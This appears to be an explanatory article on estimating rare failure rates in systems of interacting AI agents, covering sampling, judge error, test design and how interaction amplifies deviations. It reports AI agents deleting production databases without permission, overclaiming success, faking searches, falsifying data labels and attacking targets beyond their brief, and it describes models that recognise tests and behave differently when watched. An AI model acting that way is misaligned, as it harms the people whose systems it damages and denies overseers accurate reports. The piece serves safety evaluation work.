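# Estimating rare failure rates in systems of interacting AI agents

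## What the failure rate of a multi-agent system is, and why it is hard to measure

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents working together on one job. Each agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model run code, query a database or send a message to another agent. The system's failure rate, p, is the probability that one complete run under stated conditions of use contains a failure defined beforehand.

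A large failure rate p is easy to measure. If a team of agents fails at one job in five, a few dozen runs will show it. The hard cases are failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing and too damaging to ignore. In April 2026, a single AI coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, so one unconfirmed call deleted both. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case, in which an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

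These incidents prove that the failure can happen, but estimating its rate would also require knowing how many times such agents ran and left the database alone.

### How a language model draws a token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

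probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a coding agent has just written "the old orders table should be", and only three continuations are possible: "archived" with a score of 8, "kept" with 6, and "dropped", which in database language means deleted, with 0. (The scores are made up, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.)

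| Temperature | "archived" | "kept" | "dropped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 26.5% | about 1 in 76 |

As the temperature rises from the lowest value to the highest, the probability of "archived" falls by about a quarter, that of "kept" rises about fifteenfold, and that of "dropped" rises by a factor of more than 100,000. The failure rate at one temperature is therefore a very poor guide to the rate at another.

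Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score, doesn't solve the problem. If that token is a mistake, the software makes the mistake every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models inside two agent frameworks on 500 software bugs, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one of those frameworks, the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Runs at temperature 0 also aren't identical, and Google Cloud warns its customers that a small amount of variation remains.

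Vendors no longer let developers choose the temperature of some current models. Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the parameter. Anyone who tests a team of agents built on these models therefore gets randomly sampled outputs, even if they don't want them.

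### Agents, rollouts and trajectories

A model on its own only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding (tools, communication protocols and memory). Many agents work in a loop. The model writes a plan and a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, the text that its next output depends on. Then the model takes another turn.

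Messages between agents travel the same way. The text one agent produces goes into another's context, and every token the second agent then generates depends on it. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits the job among specialised delegates, which generally don't see the full task. A delegate told to "clear out the unused tables" may have nothing in its context about whether anyone checked for backups. This is one reason testing the agents separately isn't enough. As Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

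Three terms make it possible to count failures. A scenario is the task, prompts, tools and data that a run starts with. A rollout is one complete run of the whole multi-agent system from a scenario. A trajectory is the full record of one rollout, including every message, tool call and environment response. Bjarnason and colleagues write a single agent's trajectory as one long string that starts with the initial context and then alternates between the model's outputs and the environment's responses. A team's trajectory interleaves the strings of all its members.

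Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" and "transcript" for much the same things, and also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation. The reverse matters more here. Agents can delete a database table and still report in their closing messages that the job went well.

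With these terms p has an exact definition:

p = Σ_s w(s) Σ_τ P(τ | s) F(τ)

The outer sum runs over scenarios s, and w(s) is the share of real use that falls in scenario s. The inner sum runs over all possible trajectories τ. P(τ | s) is the probability of trajectory τ in scenario s, and F(τ) is 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't.

That sum has too many terms to compute directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Even this model has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs, and a team of agents can easily produce tens of thousands of tokens in a rollout. We therefore have to run the system and estimate p from a sample of trajectories.

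### Where the randomness comes from

Token sampling is the obvious source of variation between runs. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverge at the fifth token. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the runs' tool calls and results diverge too. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense reimbursement task on which the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that some failures depend on which tokens are sampled, while others recur regardless.

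Conditions outside the model can also change the result of a run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits, unstable outside services, retries and timeouts. Its tests cut off any query still running after 120 seconds and scored it as wrong, so a slow server alone could turn a success into a failure. In a team of agents, the timing of messages matters too. A reviewer's objection may stop the coder's delete command if it arrives one second before the command runs, but one second after, the table is already gone.

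Numerical noise in the server that runs the model is a smaller source of variation. Rounding and the way the server groups requests can make identical inputs yield different outputs, and even this small effect can change whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced 93 identical tokens while working on a bug in the web framework Django. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

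The choice of scenario is the source of variation that testers most easily overlook, because they make the choice themselves. Suppose one scenario in a thousand leads to the failure in 10% of its rollouts and the others never do. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, but a test suite that lacks the dangerous scenario will produce no failures however long it runs.

### The database case

One invented case, with fixed numbers, will carry the calculations from here on. No such company exists, and the numbers are chosen for convenience.

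Three agents maintain a company's database. The planner decides what needs doing, the coder writes and runs the commands, and the reviewer checks the work. Each agent takes 40 turns per rollout, for a total of 120. A rollout fails if the system deletes a table that has no backup. A test rollout costs $2. The company will run the system a million times a year, and its owner will accept at most 1 failure in 10,000 rollouts.

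The $2 figure is plausible if the turns are short. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read back from a cache. A turn with 250 tokens of output, 400 of new input and 15,000 from the cache then costs about 1.6 cents, and 120 such turns cost about $1.94. Long reasoning or extra agents would raise the cost quickly. Anthropic has observed this model starting subagents to review its own work at high effort settings, but this example assumes the team stays at three agents.

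### What a tiny rate means over a million runs

A system with failure rate p fails Np times on average in N uses. Over a million runs a year, the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000 still allows an average of 100 lost tables, or roughly two a week.

The chance of at least one failure takes one more step. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses fail independently of each other, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Anthropic's guide to evaluations has the same arithmetic on a small scale: an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. (The average Np holds with or without independence. If failures tend to come in clusters, the average stays where it is, but the chance of a year with none goes up.)

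The table below applies the two formulas to the database team. Its last column uses the second formula for a test of 1,000 rollouts, which would cost $2,000.

| Failure rate | Failures expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance that 1,000 test rollouts show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the owner's limit) | 100 | practically 100% | 90% |
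| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 99.99% |

A team that fails ten times as often as the owner will accept still has more than a one in three chance of passing that test without a failure. It would then destroy about a thousand tables in its first year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that language models in general are used so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. Yang and colleagues consider the extreme case of a billion people running agents at once, where even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

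The obvious way to measure a rare failure is direct sampling, which means running the unmodified system many times and counting failures. This produces about one failure per 1/p rollouts, so the cost of each observed failure grows as 1/p. That cost is $20,000 at the owner's limit and $2 million at a rate of 1 in a million, and one failure is a weak basis for an estimate. Large academic studies are also too small to measure such low rates. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration 5,000 times, using 25.58 billion tokens in total. Even if all the runs were independent, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 61% chance of never appearing in a given configuration.

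Searching deliberately for failures, known as red teaming, takes far less effort, but Yang and colleagues point out that an input that elicits a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. The owner needs to know that frequency without a large error in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates raise false alarms and misdirect auditors.

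The database team first defines what counts as a deleted table, as one rollout and as normal use. The testers then run the real system as many times as is practical and count the failures. Next they correct for dependence, since rollouts that share a scenario or a server can provide less information than the same number of independent rollouts. If direct sampling would take too many runs, they can sample from a modified system that fails more often and reweight the results, restart from the runs that came closest to failure, or extrapolate from conditions in which failures are common. These methods are faster, but all three can go wrong in ways that plain counting can't.

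## Defining the failure, the trial and the conditions of use

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, and both counts depend on how testers define them. Before running any trials, the database team's testers should therefore decide which events count as failures, what counts as one trial, and which conditions of use the trials represent. Putting this off is risky when failures are rare. If 100,000 rollouts produce ten failures, reclassifying two borderline ones as non-failures lowers the estimate by a fifth.

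### Which events count

In the database case, a rollout fails if the system deletes a table that has no backup. This definition leaves open whether a copy on the same storage volume counts as a backup (at PocketOS such copies didn't help). It also leaves open how to classify a rollout in which the coder rebuilds the table ten turns later, or in which a permission check blocks the delete command. Suppose the testers decide that a backup must survive the rollout, that a rebuilt table still counts as a failure, and that a blocked command is a near miss to log separately. Other choices would be defensible, but they would give a different p.

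The severity threshold can matter even more. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model redo the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and an automated monitor graded each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor graded 13.62% of the tasks at severity 1 or 2, mostly for things like overclaiming success. Grades of 3 or above, which cover actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, were more than 200 times rarer, at 34 tasks (0.063%).

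### One trial is one whole rollout

The owner's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to rollouts. If the failure rate were instead 1 in 10,000 per turn, and turns failed independently, a 120-turn rollout would fail with probability 1 − 0.9999^120, or about 1.2%. Readers should therefore check the denominator of any published rate first.

A deeper problem with counting turns is that a turn can't always be labelled correctly without the rest of the trajectory. For example, whether the coder's delete command does any harm depends on whether an earlier turn made a backup. Testing the coder alone doesn't help either, because the tester would give it a sensible instruction, while the real planner sometimes writes a bad one.

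In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) define a trial of a multi-agent system as one complete input to the workflow. They point out that a failure at the output can start before the last agent. An earlier agent can pass on a wrong but well-formed result, and a later one can hide the error, forward it or turn it into a different error.

The testers also need a rule for rollouts that crash. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded 3 of their 270 model calls as infrastructure errors, while Mustahsan and colleagues scored timeouts as wrong answers. For the database team, excluding crashes would be a mistake, because a rollout may crash when the coder deletes a table that the other agents need. The safest rule is to count every rollout that starts and inspect the database after each one.

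### Three rates for one system

People use "failure rate" for at least three quantities. One is the rate for a single fixed scenario s, where only the random outputs vary:

p(s) = Σ_τ P(τ | s) F(τ)

Another is p, the failure rate over the whole population of scenarios, which is the average of the p(s) weighted by w(s). The last is the probability of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N as before.

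For the database team, the earlier example of one dangerous scenario in a thousand gives these figures:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A rollout of the dangerous scenario fails | 10% |
| A rollout of any other scenario fails | 0 |
| A rollout drawn from normal use fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least one rollout fails in a day (about 2,740 rollouts) | 24% |
| At least one rollout fails in a year | practically 100% |

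All five figures are correct, but only the third can be compared with the owner's limit. A tester who happened to pick the dangerous scenario and ran it 1,000 times would overstate p a thousandfold.

Published studies differ in which rate they measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) held the prompt fixed and varied the output, sending 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The 74.0% is the share of requests whose fixed-scenario rate is high enough to show up in 10,000 tries, not a failure rate per answer. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater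 (2026) found that models with similar scores on a few samples per prompt can have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse by removing the randomness from the outputs and drawing the prompts from an artificial distribution. The resulting probability depends on both the model and that distribution, and the paper warns against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

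The failure rate in one scenario is also a poor guide to the rate in similar scenarios. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, according to the model's card. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly put it off limits.

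### The operational profile

The weights w(s) make up the operational profile, the mix of scenarios that arise in use. Nobody can list every scenario, so testers sort them into groups that they expect to differ in difficulty and estimate each group's share from a usage log.

Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula that accounts for some of the uncertainty by producing a range. If m of M logged jobs belong to a group, the group's expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). Here s is a number the tester chooses, not a scenario, and it sets how much weight prior beliefs get against the log. Suppose the database company has a log of 2,000 jobs, two of which belong to the dangerous group, and its testers set s to 2. The group's expected share then lies between about 0.1% and 0.2%, and p lies between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000.

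Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in the log itself. At 95% confidence, two sightings in 2,000 are compatible with a true share from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 280. With a 10% failure rate inside the group, p could be as low as 1 in 83,000 or as high as 1 in 2,800, and the owner's limit is in the middle of that range. The testers could run the dangerous scenario 1,000 times for $2,000 and learn its failure rate quite well, but they would still need a longer log to know whether the system meets the limit.

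The groups must also be defined by features visible in the log. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that extracts hazard statements for chemicals, and grouped the chemicals by how many statements the official record lists. They acknowledge that sorting a real usage log this way would require a stand-in, such as molecular size, because the number of statements is part of what the system has to find. They declared a profile of 20% and 80% rather than taking one from a log. The database testers would have the same problem if their dangerous group were "jobs where the backup silently failed", since an ordinary job log may not show which jobs those were.

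### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer with enough records can sample directly from past use instead of sorting jobs into groups. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model-based judges counted the known kinds. After release, the team ran the same judges on real traffic to check the forecasts.

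The main test in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team fixed its forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real outcomes. Across all the models studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, a difference of a factor of 21.

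Those forecasts are useful, but overall they were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation scored better than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

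The method loses resolution as behaviours get rarer, and the limit depends on the task:

- For new kinds of misbehaviour, the GPT-5.4 study could rule out only those above about 0.003% of turns, or 1 in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 samples.
- For known kinds, OpenAI puts the floor at 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 700,000 samples would contain three or four cases on average.
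- A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a simulation of 1 million.

The database owner's limit is well above these floors, but 700,000 rollouts at $2 each would cost $1.4 million. Regenerating one reply is also a much smaller trial than a rollout. If the testers replayed the first 119 turns from an old team and had the new team write only the last turn, they would miss any failure caused by what the new planner does at the start.

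Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. They tested this on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees. A model asked to pick the real trajectory from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the extra help. Guessing would give 50%, but a simulation that looks realistic on average may still get the rare tool response wrong that leads to a disaster.

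### When the judge is wrong

Every count depends on a judge, which may be a program, a model or a person. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless rollouts it flags.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless rollouts. On average, 100,000 rollouts contain 10 failures, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless rollouts. The apparent rate is 109 in 100,000, about 11 times the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 99.9% of rollouts correctly.

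*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation behind this result:

apparent rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × p

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this formula for language-model judges and estimating both error rates from a calibration set of outputs whose true labels are known. In the example, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 1 in 10,000, the true rate.

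In practice the correction would be nearly useless here, because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. The table shows what happens if the testers' estimate of the false-positive rate, 0.1%, is slightly wrong.

| True false-positive rate | Flags in 100,000 rollouts | "Corrected" failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 99 | −0.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 109 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.11% | 119 | 2.1 in 10,000 |

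Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the estimate would still be unreliable. The number of flags varies by about 10 between batches of 100,000 rollouts, so the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.2 in 10,000, which is larger than the rate itself.

Calibration sets are also far too small for rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, using a calibration set with 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the model got 91 right. A set that size can be adequate for common events, but the database team's judge, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would have a 91% chance of making no false alarms on 94 harmless rollouts. Measuring that rate to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 labelled harmless rollouts.

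In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends checking Youden's J, which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, before trusting a correction. That check identifies bad judges, but it would miss the problem here. J is 0.899 in the example, which is very good, and the correction still fails because p is so small. Fiedler also warns that J can vary with the model being judged. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. If the database company changes the model behind its coder, it can't assume that the old calibration still holds.

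A better plan is to review all 109 flags by hand. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they throw out the 100 false alarms and keep the 9 real failures. But they can't find the failure that the judge missed, which is among the 99,891 unflagged rollouts. Checking 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. If the judge's sensitivity were 20%, the reviewers would find 2 failures instead of 9. If they still assumed it was 90%, they would report a rate of about 1 in 45,000, well inside the owner's limit.

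Sensitivity that low does occur. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No correction can recover a rate from zero flags. The judge tended to miss defects that only show up across several turns, such as an order that ignores an allergy the customer has just mentioned.

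Part of the cause was that the scoring form had no category for faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about these faults, and 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". The final check didn't read those scores anyway.

Testers should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, for example by planting known failures and seeing how many reach the final count. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method probably overestimates sensitivity. The database team can also avoid much of the problem by having a program compare the tables and backups before and after each rollout, instead of asking a language model to read the trajectory.

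### When the models recognise a test

Conditions of use include one thing that testers can't set directly, which is whether the models take the situation to be real. If they recognise a test in a share a of rollouts, the measured rate is

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose the database team fails in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does. If it suspects a test in half of the rollouts, the testers measure 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. If it suspects a test in 99% of them, they measure 1 in a million.

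Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether trajectories came from a test, it answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests, 5.38% of those from real use and 5.12% of those from simulated deployment. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Newer models are also more likely to think about being tested without being prompted, which is different from recognising a test when asked. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original traffic. Anthropic also reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

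The evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

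A test can also overestimate the failure rate, because a model that believes a database is fake may delete tables that it would have protected in a real company. The AI Security Institute couldn't tell how much this explained Astra's simulated attacks, because the model often considered that its surroundings might not be real.

Dropping the rollouts in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. When OpenAI did this for the coding tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% before those rollouts were dropped, so the ranking of the two models did not change. The absolute rate is less certain, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The database testers would do better to remove the cues by using real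 job requests, realistic table names and a history of ordinary work instead of an empty server with one conspicuously unprotected table.

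## What interaction between agents does to variance and to rare failures

The database owner cares about whether a rollout fails (F = 1) or doesn't (F = 0). If the probability of failure is p, the variance of F is p(1 − p), and as long as p is below one half, this variance shrinks whenever failures become rarer. So the common claim that interaction between agents makes a system's behaviour more variable and its dangerous failures rarer can't be true of the variance of F. It can only be right about some other variance, such as that of the agents' wording or of the number of commands they run, and that variance doesn't determine p.

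When rollouts are independent, each one adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the failure count, where p is the failure rate, however many agents take part. Suppose a team of 3 and a team of 300 both fail in 1 of 10,000 rollouts on average. In 100,000 rollouts, each team would fail 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If a rollout costs $2 for the small team and the price is proportional to the number of agents, the test costs $200,000 for the small team and $20 million for the large one. Extra agents can also change p and make it harder to predict from the system's design.

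The law of total variance shows where the variance comes from:

Var(F) = E[Var(F | s)] + Var(E[F | s])

The first term is the average variance among rollouts of the same scenario s. The second is the variance of the failure rate across scenarios. In the earlier example of one dangerous scenario in a thousand, the first term is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and the second is about 0.00001. They add up to 0.0001, which is p(1 − p) after rounding. If the dangerous scenario were ten times rarer but failed every time, all of the variance would lie between scenarios, and the total would still be 0.0001.

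The same kind of split can show when an apparent difference between agents is unreliable. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) examined simulated traffic in which language models drive the cars. Some cars seemed to drive more aggressively than others, but in most runs the variation between successive decisions was larger than the variation between cars, and a car's tendency to speed up or brake didn't carry over reliably to the next run. A reviewer agent that looks strict in a handful of rollouts may likewise look that way by chance.

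### A chain that damps or amplifies deviations

Interaction does affect the variance of quantities that build up over a rollout. Let x_t be a number that measures how far the team has strayed from a sound plan after turn t. In a toy chain, each turn multiplies the earlier deviation by a and adds fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

x_t = a · x_(t−1) + noise

Given the previous deviation, the variance of the next one is 1 and its mean is a · x_(t−1). The law of total variance therefore gives V_t = 1 + a² V_(t−1), where V_t is the variance after turn t. Starting from zero, the variance after n turns is

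V_n = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(n−1)) = (1 − a^(2n)) / (1 − a²)

(For a = 1 the sum is n.) Suppose the noise is normally distributed and a rollout fails if the deviation is above 10 after turn 20.

| a | Variance after 20 turns | Standard deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 | about 1 in 178,000 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.3% |
| 1.1 | 211 | 14.5 | 25% |

When the danger threshold is fixed, higher variance makes the failure more common. Raising a from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the variance by about 40 and the failure rate by more than 40,000.

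This result depends on the typical rollout being safe. If a misleading prompt shifts the average deviation to 12, past the threshold, 81% of rollouts fail with the smallest spread in the table and 55% with the largest. More spread lowers the failure rate in this case because it leaves more rollouts within the threshold.

The chain is also a poor model of long rollouts when a is above 1. At a = 1.1, the variance would reach about 41 billion by turn 120, whereas a real team has only a limited number of tables to delete. At a = 0.9, the variance levels off at 5.3.

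*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured something close to *a* for one kind of deviation. The researchers showed an agent five other agents' answers to questions about human values, after pushing some of those answers towards an extreme. For each unit by which the others' average moved, the agent's own answers moved by 0.32 to 0.61 units, averaged over 56 values and depending on the model. At that rate, deviations in the toy chain would die out within a few turns. However, the response varied widely between values. When the researchers stacked agents in successive layers, a disturbance faded quickly for a value with a response of 0.28 and persisted for one with a response of 0.98. A team can therefore damp most deviations and still pass on a few almost intact, and a rare failure might depend on one of those few.

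Real workflows branch, and agents make more than one kind of error, so *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number a with matrices. One matrix describes how errors in incoming messages change an agent's input, and another describes how the agent's output responds. The researchers fitted these matrices on teams of Qwen models in six workflows and multiplied them along each workflow. The resulting scores ranked setups by their sensitivity to injected errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against measurements, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps. But the scores don't estimate the probability that the task fails.

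### Failures that need several lapses

Interaction can make a failure rare when the failure requires several things to go wrong. Suppose the database team loses a table only if the planner forgets to order a backup, the coder deletes the table without checking, and the reviewer approves the deletion anyway. If each lapse has a probability of 2% and the lapses are independent, the failure rate is

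0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 8 in a million. That is well within the owner's limit, although a million rollouts a year would still destroy about eight tables. If any one of the three lapses were enough to lose the table, the same agents would fail in 5.9% of rollouts.

The first rate is so low because the failure requires multiple lapses and the lapses are independent. Agents that share a model or read each other's messages may well lapse together, in which case multiplying their individual lapse rates gives too low an estimate.

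### Small perturbations in committees of models

Real teams may damp or amplify small differences. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) found that discussion amplified them. They had committees of five agents discuss policy problems with three options each for 20 rounds. They ran the model on their own hardware with all randomness switched off, so exact reruns produced identical records. Then they varied only the wording or formatting of each problem, using 20 versions that kept every fact and option the same. Across almost all of the 12 problems, the committees' preferences moved further apart as the rounds went on. Harmless rewording often changed the final decision, and did so more often, on average, than when the agents judged the problem once without discussion.

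The researchers also reran identical committees through commercial services at temperature 0, where noise in the servers still causes small differences. For one problem they report how fast the distance between runs grew per round:

| Committee | Growth rate per round |
|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 |
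| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 |

The last rate corresponds to growth of about 10% per round, similar to a = 1.1 in the toy chain. The others are weaker evidence of amplification, because the same calculation gives about 0.05 when noise only accumulates, as it does at a = 1. Assigning roles raised the rate in one case and lowered it in the other, so the table doesn't support a simple rule that diversity makes committees unstable. Memory seems to have a more consistent effect. When Shimao and colleagues cut the agents' memory of past arguments from a depth of 15 to 3, the growth rate fell in all four problems.

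In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the same researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), looked for the point at which runs separate. They replayed a committee's discussion exactly, then nudged the model's internal state while it produced a single token. When the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores, the nudge changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When one token was clearly ahead, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials.

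The researchers followed 15 of the changed runs to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but only four showed a change in the agents' preferences or decision, and only three (20%) ended with a different final decision. The researchers picked these runs because the runs had already branched, and the largest nudges were as big as the internal state, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a stray token changes the decision.

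A single model can diverge in much the same way. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) disturbed the input of a small reasoning model very slightly. The disturbance usually had no visible effect until one token changed, and then the texts diverged quickly. In a team, the changed text also enters the other agents' contexts. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai didn't compare their results with a single agent's, so their experiment can't show how much this adds to the divergence.

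### Interaction that steadies behaviour

In some experiments, however, communication made agents' behaviour more stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had small models play ten rounds of this game, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. They tested four models in six settings, with 100 games each, and found that messages made behaviour significantly smoother in 17 of the 24 combinations and significantly rougher in none.

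This is evidence that cooperation became more stable over time, but it doesn't show that runs became more alike. The researchers averaged cooperation across all games in each round and scored how far that average jumped around a smooth curve, with 0 meaning perfectly smooth. If every game alternated between cooperation and defection in step, the score would be high even though the games were identical. Something like this seems to have happened at temperature 0, where the games barely varied but two of the models still scored 0.52 in most settings without messages. Messages caused instability in two of the temperature-0 combinations, and one-word messages sometimes did the same in larger networks.

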